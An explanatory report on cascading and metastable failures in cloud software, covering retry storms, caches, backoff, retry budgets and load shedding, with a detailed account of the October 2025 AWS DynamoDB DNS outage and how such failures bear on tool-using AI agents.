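# Cascading failures in cloud software and what they imply for AI agents that use tools

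## Cloud services, AI agents and how failures spread

A cascading failure is a failure in one part of a system that causes failures in other parts. These failures occur in power grids and banks as well as software. In cloud computing, companies rent computers, storage and ready-made programs over the internet from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Thousands of unrelated websites and apps may depend on one component, so a small fault in it can take them all offline for hours. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Many of those tools are ordinary cloud software, so faults in the cloud can disrupt agents, and agents can also cause faults in cloud services.

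### A request through a cloud application

When a customer uses a phone to open an online shop's page for a pair of boots, the phone's browser is the client, the program that sends the request. The browser has the shop's name but needs a numerical address, which it gets from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. If DNS returns no answer, the client cannot reach the shop, even if the shop's servers are working.

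The address usually leads to a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over many identical servers. To receive traffic, a server has to keep passing short automatic tests called health checks. The chosen server runs the shop's product service, the program that builds the page. The program first looks for the boots in a cache, a fast store of recently requested data. It queries the database, which is slower and holds the permanent record, only if the cache has no copy.

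Load is the work that arrives each second, and capacity is the work the system can do in a second. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) measures both in abstract units: a system with a capacity of 100 units can handle 100 one-unit requests a second, or 50 two-unit requests. When load exceeds capacity, requests wait in a queue. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a server that takes 100 milliseconds to process a request and has a queue that holds ten times as many requests as it can process at once. When the queue is full, a request waits one second before the server starts on it, so the customer gets the page after 1.1 seconds instead of 0.1, even though the server is no slower.

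A timeout is the longest time a client will wait for an answer. Programmers set one because a waiting client ties up memory and connections. After a timeout or an error, the client often sends the request again, which is called a retry. Retries often work because many faults are brief or affect only some requests. The AWS article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because the client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. This does no harm while failures are rare, but if the server is slow because it is overloaded, every retry adds to the load.

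A timeout also doesn't show whether a request succeeded. The server may have charged the customer's card but failed to report it. AWS therefore advises programmers to make operations idempotent, so that carrying them out twice has the same effect as carrying them out once.

Cloud providers guard against local faults by running data centers in many places. A region is a geographic area with its own data centers, and each region contains several availability zones with separate power and networking. TechChannel counts 123 zones in 39 regions at AWS. This separation helps only if the surviving sites have enough spare capacity. In another of Google's examples, one cluster of servers handles 1,000 requests a second until a second cluster fails and its traffic moves over, raising the load to 1,200. Servers in the first cluster then crash or miss their deadlines, and the rate of successful requests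 drops well below the original 1,000. The load balancer worked as designed, but redirecting the traffic spread the failure from one cluster to the other.

Everything so far belongs to the data plane, the part of a service that does its main job. The control plane creates, configures and repairs the resources behind it. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that to launch a virtual server, the control plane must find a physical machine with room, attach network interfaces, prepare a disk, issue credentials and apply security rules. Because it has more parts, the control plane is statistically more likely to fail than the data plane. AWS reported that during its outage of December 2021, servers that were already running kept working, but the API for launching new ones returned errors. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from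 others.) A shop affected this way could keep selling boots but couldn't add servers to handle a surge in customers.

### A task carried out by an agent

Suppose the shop's manager tells an agent to find the boots that are out of stock and mark them as such on the site. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would then follow, and other agents work in much the same way. A program on the user's machine assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it over the internet to the model. The model replies with either a final answer, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. For the manager's task, one call might query the stock database,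 another change a product record, and a third load the page to see whether the change worked.

An agent's tool call to the shop's software may go through the same DNS, load balancer, cache and database as the customer's request, and it can time out in the same way. An agent with enough permissions can also launch or delete servers through the control plane. Some tools are programs on the user's own machine. Others come from outside suppliers through MCP servers, which follow a common standard for connecting tools to models. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

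An agent calls the model before each tool call and once more after the last, so a task with 20 sequential tool calls needs 21 model calls, or 41 requests in all. If each request independently failed 1% of the time and the program never retried, about a third of such tasks would fail before finishing. This gives agent developers a strong reason to add retries, especially since an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, as Bolin mentions.

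The prompt also grows at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), a task of 100 steps ends with a prompt of about 100,000 tokens, but by then the agent has sent about five million in total. Model services avoid most of the repeated work with their own cache, which stores the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. The cache works only when the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did. An early version of Codex caused cache misses by listing some of its tools in a varying order.

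Few users run a large model themselves, so many agents share a handful of model services. On September 29, 2026, a disruption at Anthropic affected its chat site, developer console, API and two agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, within the same hour. In *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), the company first wrote that "retrying may succeed". Later, when a second problem stopped many people from signing in, it asked those still signed in not to sign out. A business with ten agents on that service, each doing a different job, could have had trouble with all ten at once. Engineers call it a correlated failure when many components fail at the same time for the same reason.

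Agents also depend on each other. An experimental feature of Claude Code, off by default, lets one session act as team lead and start others as teammates. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each agent has a mailbox, a file where the others write messages, and the team shares a task list. A file lock stops two agents from claiming the same task. Agents may also edit the same project files and call the same outside APIs, though Anthropic recommends a single session for work that involves repeated edits to one file. The software checks the format of every message and discards any that are malformed. A correctly formatted message can still contain a false statement, and the agent that receives it may base its own work on that statement.

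### Why a failure can outlast its cause

The shop's database can answer 300 requests a second. The owners put a cache in front of it that answers 90% of all requests, so the shop can serve 3,000 a second, with 2,700 answered by the cache and 300 by the database. Huang and colleagues use these figures to show why operators accept the risk, since the cache lets the same database serve ten times as many customers. The load on the database is the total load multiplied by the share of requests that miss the cache. If the hit rate falls from 90% to 80%, the database receives 600 requests a second, twice what it can handle. If the cache restarts empty, the database receives all 3,000.

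The restart is the trigger, the event that starts the failure. The cache is running again a minute later, but it is empty, and the product service copies an item into it only after the database has returned that item. The database is now so far behind that its responses arrive after the service has timed out. Nothing goes into the cache, so the next request for the same boots goes to the database too. This loop is the sustaining effect, the feedback that keeps a system failing after the trigger has gone. It occurs even without retries, although retries would make it worse.

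Bronson and colleagues described this kind of cache failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Huang and colleagues later reproduced it in a small web application with a database of 34.6 million entries, a one-gigabyte cache and a one-second timeout. They deleted the most popular items from the cache and watched for an hour to see whether the application recovered. At low request rates it recovered even when they wiped the whole cache, but at higher rates smaller losses were enough to leave it stuck. A two-second timeout let it survive larger losses but made it slower to detect failed requests. They expected a stuck cache to refill eventually, as long as an occasional request got through in time, but counted an hour without recovery as a failure because outages of that length are costly.

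To break the loop, the operators have to cut the load below what the database can handle with an empty cache. In the shop's case, they have to turn away more than nine in ten customers until the cache begins to fill. Google gives a similar figure for servers that crash under overload. If a service was healthy at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000, cutting the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not save it, because by then only a few servers are up at any moment. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

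Google reserves the term cascading failure for a failure that grows "as a result of positive feedback". This report also uses it for simpler cases, such as a website that goes down when its database stops and recovers when the database does. An agent that halts because its model service is down is one of these simpler cases. The failure would sustain itself only if agents responded in a way that kept the service down. Retries are an obvious way this could happen. Prompt cache misses may be another, because the service has to do far more work to handle the same number of requests, though Bolin describes misses only in terms of speed and cost.

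### What public incident reports contain

Outsiders learn about large outages mainly from public incident reports, in which a provider explains what failed, why, and what it will change. AWS calls its reports Post-Event Summaries. Under its published criteria, a problem must have "broad and significant customer impact" and meet at least one of three conditions: it made a significant percentage of control plane requests fail, it affected a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure, resources or APIs, or it resulted from a total power failure or a significant network failure. Each summary stays online for at least five years. AWS lists 18 summaries from April 2011 to October 2025, slightly more than one a year.

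According to *After an incident*, Microsoft generally publishes a preliminary review of its largest incidents within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days. A recent example in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), covering the night of September 30, 2026, gives the start and end of the disruption to the minute, lists the networking products involved, and explains that some gateways could not fetch their configuration from the control plane. The notices companies post during an outage are much less detailed. Anthropic posted six between 14:21 and 15:11 UTC during its September incident, which had begun at 14:00, and none gave a cause.

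These reports are a skewed sample. AWS decides which events are "significant" and gives no numerical threshold. In July 2022, customers in one of its US regions lost 38 services for 2.8 hours after a power failure, and Data Center Knowledge's *AWS Outage Aftermath* (2023) found no summary of it five months later. The AWS list still has no entry for any event in 2022. Amazon says its internal reviews cover a wider range of incidents, "irrespective of customer impact". Outsiders can therefore see how severe failures unfold, but they cannot work out how often an empty cache or a burst of retries passes without causing a failure.

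The company whose service failed writes the report, and its readers include the company's own customers. AWS's criteria do not require an outside investigator like those who examine plane crashes. Even a candid report may not fully explain the mechanism of the failure. Huang and colleagues read hundreds of reports in search of failures that had outlasted their triggers. Durations and lists of affected services were usually easy to find, but some reports did not make clear whether a feedback loop had been at work, so those failures could be classified only as plausible cases. To follow one loop from beginning to end, the researchers had to use internal measurements from Twitter, where two of them worked.

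## Retry storms and failures that outlast their cause

The shop's stuck cache is an example of a metastable failure, in which a sustaining effect keeps the failure going after its trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. Engineers already knew many of these failures by separate names, such as "death spiral" and "persistent congestion", but the cases looked so different that it was hard to see what they shared. The most common kind is the retry storm, in which clients cause or prolong an overload by resending failed or late requests.

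### Stable, vulnerable and failed

Bronson and colleagues distinguish three states of a system. A stable system has a low enough load to recover from a temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system also handles its normal load, but a large enough trigger can push it into the third state, metastable failure. Its goodput, the rate at which it completes useful work, then drops very low and stays low after the trigger is gone.

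Huang and colleagues illustrate a failure that outlasts its cause with a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background job temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out, clients resend them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the job ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the server is still receiving 1,400 requests a second, so requests keep timing out and clients keep resending them. If clients never send a request more than twice, the server is stable at any load below 500, because even double that load is within its capacity. At 700 it is vulnerable, although it normally answers every request on time and has 30% of its capacity to spare.

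Adding retries can turn a small outage into a retry storm, and everyday measurements can hide this risk. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, points out that adding retries lowers a service's day-to-day error rate, so a team that reviews its metrics every week may conclude that more retries are better.

### Evidence from outages and bug reports

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports for metastable failures. They looked for feedback loops and for typical repairs, such as a deep cut in load. They found 21 cases and added the one from Twitter, making 22 failures at 11 organizations. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade were metastable.

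Undetected software bugs and engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration changes, made up about 45% of the triggers. Load spikes played a part in about 35% of the incidents, and 45% had more than one trigger. Retries sustained the failure in more than half of the incidents. Huang and colleagues say the outages lasted from 1.5 to 73.5 hours, but their table also lists an Azure outage of 1.15 hours and one of about ten minutes at the messaging company Ably. Engineers used load shedding in over 55% of the cases, refusing or dropping some requests so that the system could serve the rest.

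Retries can come from within a service as well as from its customers. In April 2011, AWS had an outage that lasted almost 67 hours after a faulty network change. *Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the failure spread through Elastic Block Store, which provides disks for AWS's virtual servers and keeps copies of the same data on several storage servers. When some storage servers lost contact with the ones that held their copies, they began making new copies elsewhere. The copying requests triggered a hidden bug that crashed more storage servers, which led to more copying. Engineers had to turn off the copying by hand and add capacity.

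Cloud providers' reports rarely describe the code, so Qian and colleagues studied open-source software. Among 13,455 bug reports from 13 widely used systems, they found 33 "vicious cycles", in which an event degrades the system and the degradation causes more such events. Retries without proper limits caused 24% of them. Another 22% were "deadly retries", where a request crashes one server and the client then sends it to the next. The largest group, 36%, came from recovery attempts that made things worse.

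One of these bugs was in Hadoop, a system that stores large files across many machines. Each storage server sends a coordinator short messages, called heartbeats, to show that it is still running. In a cluster of 600 servers, the coordinator missed one server's heartbeat, marked the server as dead, and began arranging new copies of its more than 10,000 blocks of data. This kept the coordinator so busy that it missed heartbeats from healthy servers, marked them as dead too, and took on even more copying, until the whole cluster went down. It could not tell a dead server from one whose heartbeat was delayed by the coordinator's own copying work. The developers made several changes, but the problem came back and they had to redesign how the coordinator handled heartbeats. According to their developers, 27% of the fixes in the study were incomplete.

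### How a surge becomes a retry storm

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, built a small model of a retry storm. In each time step, clients send 30 new requests and the server can process up to 35, in order of arrival. A "retrier", which represents all the clients, resends each unanswered request every four steps until it is answered. Normally, answers arrive in time to avoid retries, and the server has spare capacity for five requests a step.

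Suppose the load jumps to 65 requests a step for three steps. That is 30 more per step than the server can process, so the backlog grows to 90. The server can process 90 requests in less than three steps, so it answers even the last one in the queue before the retrier resends it. The load then returns to 30, and the backlog shrinks by five a step until it is gone after 18 steps.

If the surge lasts five steps instead of three, the backlog reaches 150 requests, which take the server more than four steps to process. The backlog begins to shrink as before, but some requests from the end of the surge soon reach a four-step wait, and the retrier resends them. These retries join the queue and push the wait for the requests behind them past four steps too. Before long there is a retry for every new request, so 60 requests a step arrive at a server that can process 35, and the queue grows by 25 a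 step. Eight steps after the surge ends, the queue holds about 290 requests. The wait is then more than eight steps, so the retrier starts to send each request a third time.

Much of the server's work is now wasted, because it answers a request and later spends the same effort on the duplicate. When retries make up half the queue, the server completes only 17 or 18 useful requests per step, while 30 new ones arrive. Demand has returned to its level before the surge, and the server is working as fast as ever, but it falls further behind with each step.

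Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran the model with a safe surge and an unsafe one. The safe surge caused a brief disruption and momentarily raised goodput, because the server had more requests to answer. After the unsafe surge, goodput collapsed and the number of unanswered requests grew without limit. The paper also gives a cutoff for the number of unanswered requests, (s − r) × T, where s is the server's capacity, r the normal load and T the number of steps between retries. With s = 35, r = 30 and T = 4, the cutoff is 20. Twenty unanswered requests produce an average of five retries a step, which equals the server's spare capacity. Retries alone cannot overload the server below this cutoff, and the server may still recover above it, as it does after the three-step surge.

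A server can stay overloaded after a surge in traffic ends, even when its clients limit their retries. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by AWS and university researchers, describes a simulated server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives five. Its clients time out after five seconds and retry up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. With room for 150 requests in the queue, the server was still overloaded when the simulation ended half an hour later. With room for only 35, it recovered. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as the clients wait, so the server spends its time on requests that the clients have already given up on. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so the answers arrive in time.

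This server was only half loaded before the surge, so a simple check of spare capacity would have missed the problem. Isaacs and colleagues want to find such settings before they cause an outage. Trying every combination on a live service would be impractical, so they start with a mathematical model that runs in seconds. They then check its predictions in a simulator, and finally in an emulator that runs a dummy service on Amazon's infrastructure. The emulator reproduced the failure, but retries made up a 20% larger share of requests than in the simulator, a difference the researchers had not yet explained. They have simulated at most three services that depend on each other, far fewer than a large cloud outage involves.

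### Retries at several layers

A customer's request often passes through a chain of services, and each may retry its calls to the next. If each of k layers makes up to n attempts, one request at the top can become nᵏ requests at the bottom. In an example from AWS, a chain of five calls ends in a database, and each layer tries three times. The first layer makes three calls, the second turns them into nine, and the database receives 243. This worst case happens when the database keeps failing and each layer retries independently. It is most likely when the database is already overloaded.

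AWS therefore advises programmers to retry at only one layer, which would limit the database to three requests in this example. But if the top layer does the retrying, the services in between may repeat work they had already finished. An agent that repeats failed tool calls adds another layer of retries. With three attempts, it would raise AWS's worst case from 243 requests to 729.

### Is overload the cause?

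Huang and colleagues treat metastable failure as a lasting overload. They classify both the trigger and the sustaining effect by whether they add load or reduce capacity, and they count a retry storm as added load. Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that this account describes the failure's symptoms but leaves out its cause. In their model, retries add load, duplicates reduce useful capacity, and each effect worsens the other.

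Their own explanation starts from components that each act to return to a good state. They measure a component's distance from that state with a number called its potential, which is zero in the good state. For the server, it is the number of requests in the queue beyond the 35 it can process in one step. For the retrier, it is the number of unanswered requests above the cutoff of 20. Neither component's actions ever raise its own potential. The server recovers if fewer than 35 requests and retries arrive each step, and the retrier recovers if it receives more answers than new requests.

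After an unsafe surge, the retrier and the server keep each other from recovering. The retrier resends its overdue requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order and spends much of its time on duplicates, which doesn't shorten the retrier's list. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such a loop a metastable fault, defined as a cycle of components in which each can take an action that raises the next one's potential, or fails to lower it when it is above zero. They prove that, under their model's assumptions, a metastable failure requires such a loop. Engineers can look for one by checking components in pairs, without analyzing the whole system at once.

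Whether the loop leads to a failure depends on scheduling, the order and timing of what the components do. If the server in the model answered new requests before retries, it would recover from the same surge with the same clients.

The paper's second case comes from an internal report by an unnamed gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. When an active server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the rest took over their work and became too busy to send heartbeats. The manager treated them as failed and put them to sleep too. Sleep took effect at once, but waking a server took longer because it could involve setting up a virtual machine. By the time the replacements were ready, the other servers were asleep, so the replacements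 were also overloaded and missed their heartbeats. The number of active servers kept rising and falling, even after the crashed machines had recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues reproduced this in a model with 40 servers, then designed a manager that waits before it puts a server to sleep. The wait has to be longer than the time needed to wake a server plus the heartbeat timeout, so that every replacement is running before any server goes to sleep. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10 seconds, the manager has to wait more than 70 seconds. They proved that this manager always recovers, but only in a simplified model in which servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active.

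They present the case as one that the overload account misses, but overload was still part of the loop. Although the manager was never overloaded and queueing delays played no part, the active servers missed their heartbeats because they were overloaded. The case does show that a metastable failure can look quite different from a traffic jam. Qian and colleagues provide better evidence against a pure overload account, because only 42% of the vicious cycles they studied needed a heavy workload to start. In the database Cassandra, for example, a bug made upgraded and older machines wrongly report that their data layouts differed. This error spread from machine to machine and caused a storm of pointless requests to correct the supposed difference.

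The overload account is probably more useful during an outage, since cutting load helped in most of the surveyed cases. The causal account is more useful when designing a system, because it applies to loops that nobody would find by measuring load.

### Remedies and what they cost

Programmers usually try exponential backoff first, which makes the client wait longer after each failed attempt, typically twice as long. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, this ends the retry storm because the waits eventually grow long enough for the server to clear its queue. Qian and colleagues applied backoff to four real bugs, and it prevented the vicious cycle in three. It failed in the fourth because the retry was sent inside a heartbeat, which the system could not delay.

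Backoff slows recovery from brief faults, and long waits can cause errors of their own. In one of the Hadoop bugs, the server cached the data that a retry needed, but the data had always expired if the client waited too long. Programmers therefore cap the wait. During a long outage, though, all the clients reach the cap and keep retrying at that interval, so AWS usually limits the number of attempts as well.

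Backoff also works badly when clients retry at the same time. If a thousand clients receive an error at the same moment and all wait 50 milliseconds, a thousand retries arrive together. The remedy is jitter, a random change to each delay. AWS's *Retry behavior* documents the software libraries that customers use to call AWS. In these libraries, the delay is a random number between 0 and 1, multiplied by the smaller of 20 seconds and b × 2ʳ, where r is 0 for the first retry and 1 for the second. The base b is 50 milliseconds after a brief fault such as a lost connection, or one second if the service refused the request because the client had sent too many. Jitter spreads retries out but does not reduce their number. With the default of three attempts, a client that loses its connection waits at most 150 milliseconds in total across both retries, which gives an overloaded server little relief.

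During a longer overload, these libraries rely on a retry budget. Each client starts with 500 tokens and uses 14 for a retry after a brief fault or 5 for a retry after a refusal. It gets those tokens back if the retry succeeds, and it gains one token whenever a request succeeds on the first try. The budget begins to drain when about 22% of requests keep failing because of faults. In a complete outage, a client can send 35 retries at 14 tokens each, after which it tries each request only once. AWS made the current version the default on November 10, 2026, though not yet in every library.

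With the budget, some requests fail that another try would have saved. The budget also never blocks a first attempt, so it can't reduce the load below the level of customers' original requests. Reducing the load to that level would be enough in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, where 30 new requests arrive per step at a server that can process 35. It would not help the shop with the empty cache, whose database is far over its limit even without retries. AWS also offers an adaptive mode that can hold back first attempts. It suggests this mode for programs that send many calls to a single resource, including some AI workloads, but not as a general default, because a limit on one resource slows the client's requests to all the others.

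A circuit breaker goes further than a retry budget and stops all calls to a service once its errors pass a threshold. AWS is wary of circuit breakers and prefers budgets, because breakers give a system a second way of behaving, which is difficult to test, and they can add considerably to recovery time.

All of these depend on the clients. A server whose clients behave badly can protect itself by load shedding, though this turns some customers away. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends first giving answers that take less computation. Google Search, for instance, searches a smaller part of its index when overloaded. If that isn't enough, the server can return errors to the same group of clients each time, so that the others still get good service. The short queue in Isaacs and colleagues' simulation is also a form of load shedding. It protected the server,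 but it would refuse requests during a harmless burst that a longer queue could have absorbed.

Load shedding sometimes comes too late. In the Twitter case, which Huang and colleagues describe from internal data, a load test on a busy day left a service with a long queue. The waiting requests took up memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection (freeing memory it no longer needs). That slowed its handling of requests and made the queue longer. The operators began to shed load about 35 minutes after the peak and later cut it to more than 20% below its level before the test. The queue was still over 50% longer than before the test, and the success rate kept falling. The service recovered only after they restarted it.

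Farahbakhsh and colleagues favor having the server put first attempts and retries in separate queues and serve the first attempts first. In their model, this ends the retry storm without rejecting requests or adding the delays of backoff. Retries must be marked so that the server can recognize them. The method works especially well in the model because the queue has no limit, so the server never loses an original request. A real server drops requests when its queue is full, and the retry may then be the only copy left. Serving first attempts first would then put the clients who had waited longest behind newer ones.

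Operators could avoid these failures by keeping their systems in the stable state, but that takes a lot of idle capacity. The server that Isaacs and colleagues simulated handles 10 requests a second, and its clients may send each request up to six times. To be safe from a surge of any size, it would have to run at fewer than 1.7 requests a second, a sixth of its capacity. Charapko, one of the researchers who first described metastable failures in 2021, argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (2024) that avoiding the vulnerable state is no real solution, and that for some systems it is impossible.

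## The AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19, 2025, DNS stopped giving out addresses for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and uses to run many of its own services. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the region did not return to normal until the following afternoon. Slack, Zoom, Snapchat and Signal were among the thousands of sites and apps that had trouble. Reuters called it the biggest internet disruption since the 2024 outage involving the security firm CrowdStrike, according to CU Boulder's news article *AWS down* (2025). The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of US companies at $500 million to $650 million, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data storage.

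Most of what outsiders know about the failure comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), published three days later. AWS describes three overlapping periods of trouble. Connections to DynamoDB failed until 2:40 AM on October 20. Customers who tried to launch new virtual servers got errors, or servers with network problems, until 1:50 PM. Some load balancers had connection errors from 5:30 AM to 2:09 PM. AWS puts the end of the outage at 2:20 PM, about 14 and a half hours after it began.

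### How DynamoDB lost its address

DynamoDB spreads its traffic in each region over hundreds of load balancers. AWS automates the DNS updates because it keeps adding capacity and replacing broken machines. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan that lists them and sets each one's share of the traffic. A second program, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan through Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work independently in three availability zones, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

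Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates DynamoDB's endpoints (the names clients use to reach the database) one by one. When it has finished, it deletes any plans much older than the one it just applied.

Just before the outage, one Enactor fell far behind. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained the delay in a talk, and Kazuya published a machine transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors take turns using a lock on each endpoint, and an Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. Normally they all get a turn, but that night this one failed to get the lock several times in a row, and its waits between attempts put it further behind. In Howard's example, which uses invented numbers, it was still working on plan 110 when another Enactor finished applying plan 145.

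The second Enactor then began its clean-up. At the same time, the slow Enactor got the lock on the main regional endpoint and replaced plan 145 with plan 110. It had checked before the delay that plan 110 was new enough, but that result was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted plan 110 because it was so old. The endpoint was now using plan 110, so deleting it removed all of the endpoint's addresses. A client that asked for DynamoDB's address got a valid reply with no addresses in it.

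The overwriting alone would have done little harm, because the next update would have corrected it. Howard said the team had expected that an old plan might sometimes replace a newer one, but not that the plan would be old enough for the clean-up to delete.

The Enactors kept running and should soon have installed the next plan. But each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could quickly go back to it. Route 53 made both changes in one transaction, so either both took effect or neither did. Because the active plan was gone, the pointer had no target, which the code could not handle. No Enactor could install a new plan, and people had to repair the record by hand.

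Demirbas calls the bug a "time-of-check to time-of-update flaw" in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025). In such a flaw, a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition may have changed. This is a kind of race condition, a bug that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Race conditions are hard to find by ordinary testing. Howard said a test might run a million times without hitting the order that triggers the bug.

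A model checker can find race conditions by going through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the system. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modelled the system with one Planner and two Enactors. The checker explored about 23,000 states and found a sequence that broke DNS. In it, the fast Enactor applies plan 4, the slow one replaces it with plan 3, and the fast one's clean-up deletes plan 3. Younas removed the fault by making the critical steps a single uninterruptible action. Demirbas, who started from Younas's model but used another tool, also found that the race appeared only after he had split the Enactor's work into separate steps. Both relied on AWS's description, so their models confirm that the sequence could cause the failure but are not independent evidence that it did.

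AWS built its own formal model after the outage. According to Howard, it showed that the original design was correct and that small later changes to the software had introduced the race. A model made at the design stage would therefore not have caught it. The engineers used Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, to compare the model with the code running that day. Some of the differences it found were simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. Amazon Q also searched megabytes of logs for the start of the failure. It found an error from more than half a minute after the record had disappeared. This error was an effect of the fault, but finding it helped the engineers narrow their search.

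### Repairing the record

In *How AWS deals with a major outage*, Gergely Orosz (2025) interviewed Gavin McCullagh, an AWS engineer who worked on the outage from start to finish. By McCullagh's account, a separate network fault misled the responders for the first half hour. Part of the network that connects one availability zone to the internet began losing data seconds before the first DynamoDB alerts. At 11:54 PM, AWS's automatic triage suggested the network was the cause. The responders agreed, because network faults often cause trouble in services that depend on the network. At 12:26 AM, a message in the incident chat made them realize something bigger was wrong with DynamoDB, and they split into two groups.

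By 12:31 AM (12:38 AM in AWS's summary), engineers had seen that DynamoDB's DNS records were wrong. One alarm had pointed directly to the cause, but Howard said that hundreds were going off in his team alone and that sorting through them took 15 minutes. He warned that adding an alarm after an incident, as engineers often do, can make the next large incident harder to diagnose. The DNS plans were also hard for tired people to compare because they had long random identifiers instead of simple numbers.

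The DynamoDB team had never overwritten these records by hand, because the automation had always done it. Many of their repair tools also worked through the Enactor, the part that had broken. At 1:15 AM, the responders forced the correct addresses into an internal network that hosts many AWS services. This restored the services that check users' identities and permissions, along with some of the tools the engineers needed. To repair the public record, they stopped the automation, deleted the broken entry and created a new one that pointed to a backup plan. DNS was correct by 2:25 AM, but some customers waited up to 15 minutes longer because DNS servers also cache the absence of an address.

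At that point the engineers knew there was a race condition but not exactly how it worked, and it could have occurred in any region. By 5:38 AM they had turned off the automation everywhere. DynamoDB kept working with its DNS records frozen because AWS adds capacity well before it needs it.

### Server leases and congestive collapse

The repair did not restore EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. AWS explains that DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical machines that host these servers. It holds a lease on each machine, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the machine's state every few minutes. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 PM, and the leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. Virtual servers that were already running kept running. But the manager cannot place a new server on a machine without a lease, so customers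 who requested one got "insufficient capacity" errors even though the machines were working.

When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 AM, the manager tried to set up new leases across the whole region. There were so many machines that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the manager queued new attempts. AWS calls this state congestive collapse.

AWS gives no figures, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a manager can process 100 attempts a second, each attempt expires after a minute, and 30,000 machines need a lease at once. The manager completes the first 6,000 attempts in time. The other 24,000 then expire, and 24,000 new ones join the end of the queue. If the manager still processes the expired attempts, that takes another four minutes, and by then the new attempts have expired too. The queue keeps growing, and no more machines get a lease. If engineers empty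 the queue and let in no more than 100 attempts a second, the manager can give the remaining 24,000 machines their leases in four minutes.

This was a metastable failure, triggered by the loss of DynamoDB and sustained by the manager's repeated attempts. The engineers had no established procedure for it. They tried several measures, which AWS does not describe, and took care not to cause further damage. At 4:14 AM they began to limit incoming work and restart selected hosts of the manager. The restarts cleared its queues, and by 5:28 AM the manager held leases on every machine in the region. The collapse added three hours to the outage.

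The next delay came from Network Manager, which sends out the settings that let virtual servers communicate. While leases were missing, a large backlog of changes had built up for servers that customers had launched or shut down. Network Manager began working through it at 5:28 AM, and by 6:21 AM its updates were delayed. Customers could launch servers again, but the new ones could not yet reach the network. AWS describes Network Manager as slow and gives no sign that it had stopped making progress. Engineers reduced its load, and delays were back to normal by 10:36 AM. They began to relax the limits on customers' requests at 11:23 AM and had removed them all by 1:50 PM.

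### Health checks that removed healthy servers

The network backlog also disrupted AWS's Network Load Balancer. On the morning of October 20, the separate system that runs this service's health checks brought new virtual servers into use before their network settings had arrived. Some checks failed even though the load balancer's own machines and the customers' servers behind it were healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, and the system removed the machine's address from DNS after each failure and put it back after each success.

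All this switching overloaded the health check system, and its checks began to run late. The delays triggered another safeguard, which removes a whole availability zone from a load balancer's DNS record when the zone appears to have failed. As a result, applications that used several zones lost working servers. If the remaining servers could not handle the traffic, customers got connection errors.

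AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and at 9:36 AM engineers switched off automatic failover between zones. All the healthy capacity came back into service and the connection errors stopped, an hour before the network backlog cleared. The false results would have done much less damage if the software had not acted on them. It is less clear whether this was a self-sustaining failure, because AWS does not say whether removing the servers caused more checks to fail. The engineers turned failover back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered. For the four and a half hours in between, the load balancers would not have moved traffic automatically if a zone had really failed.

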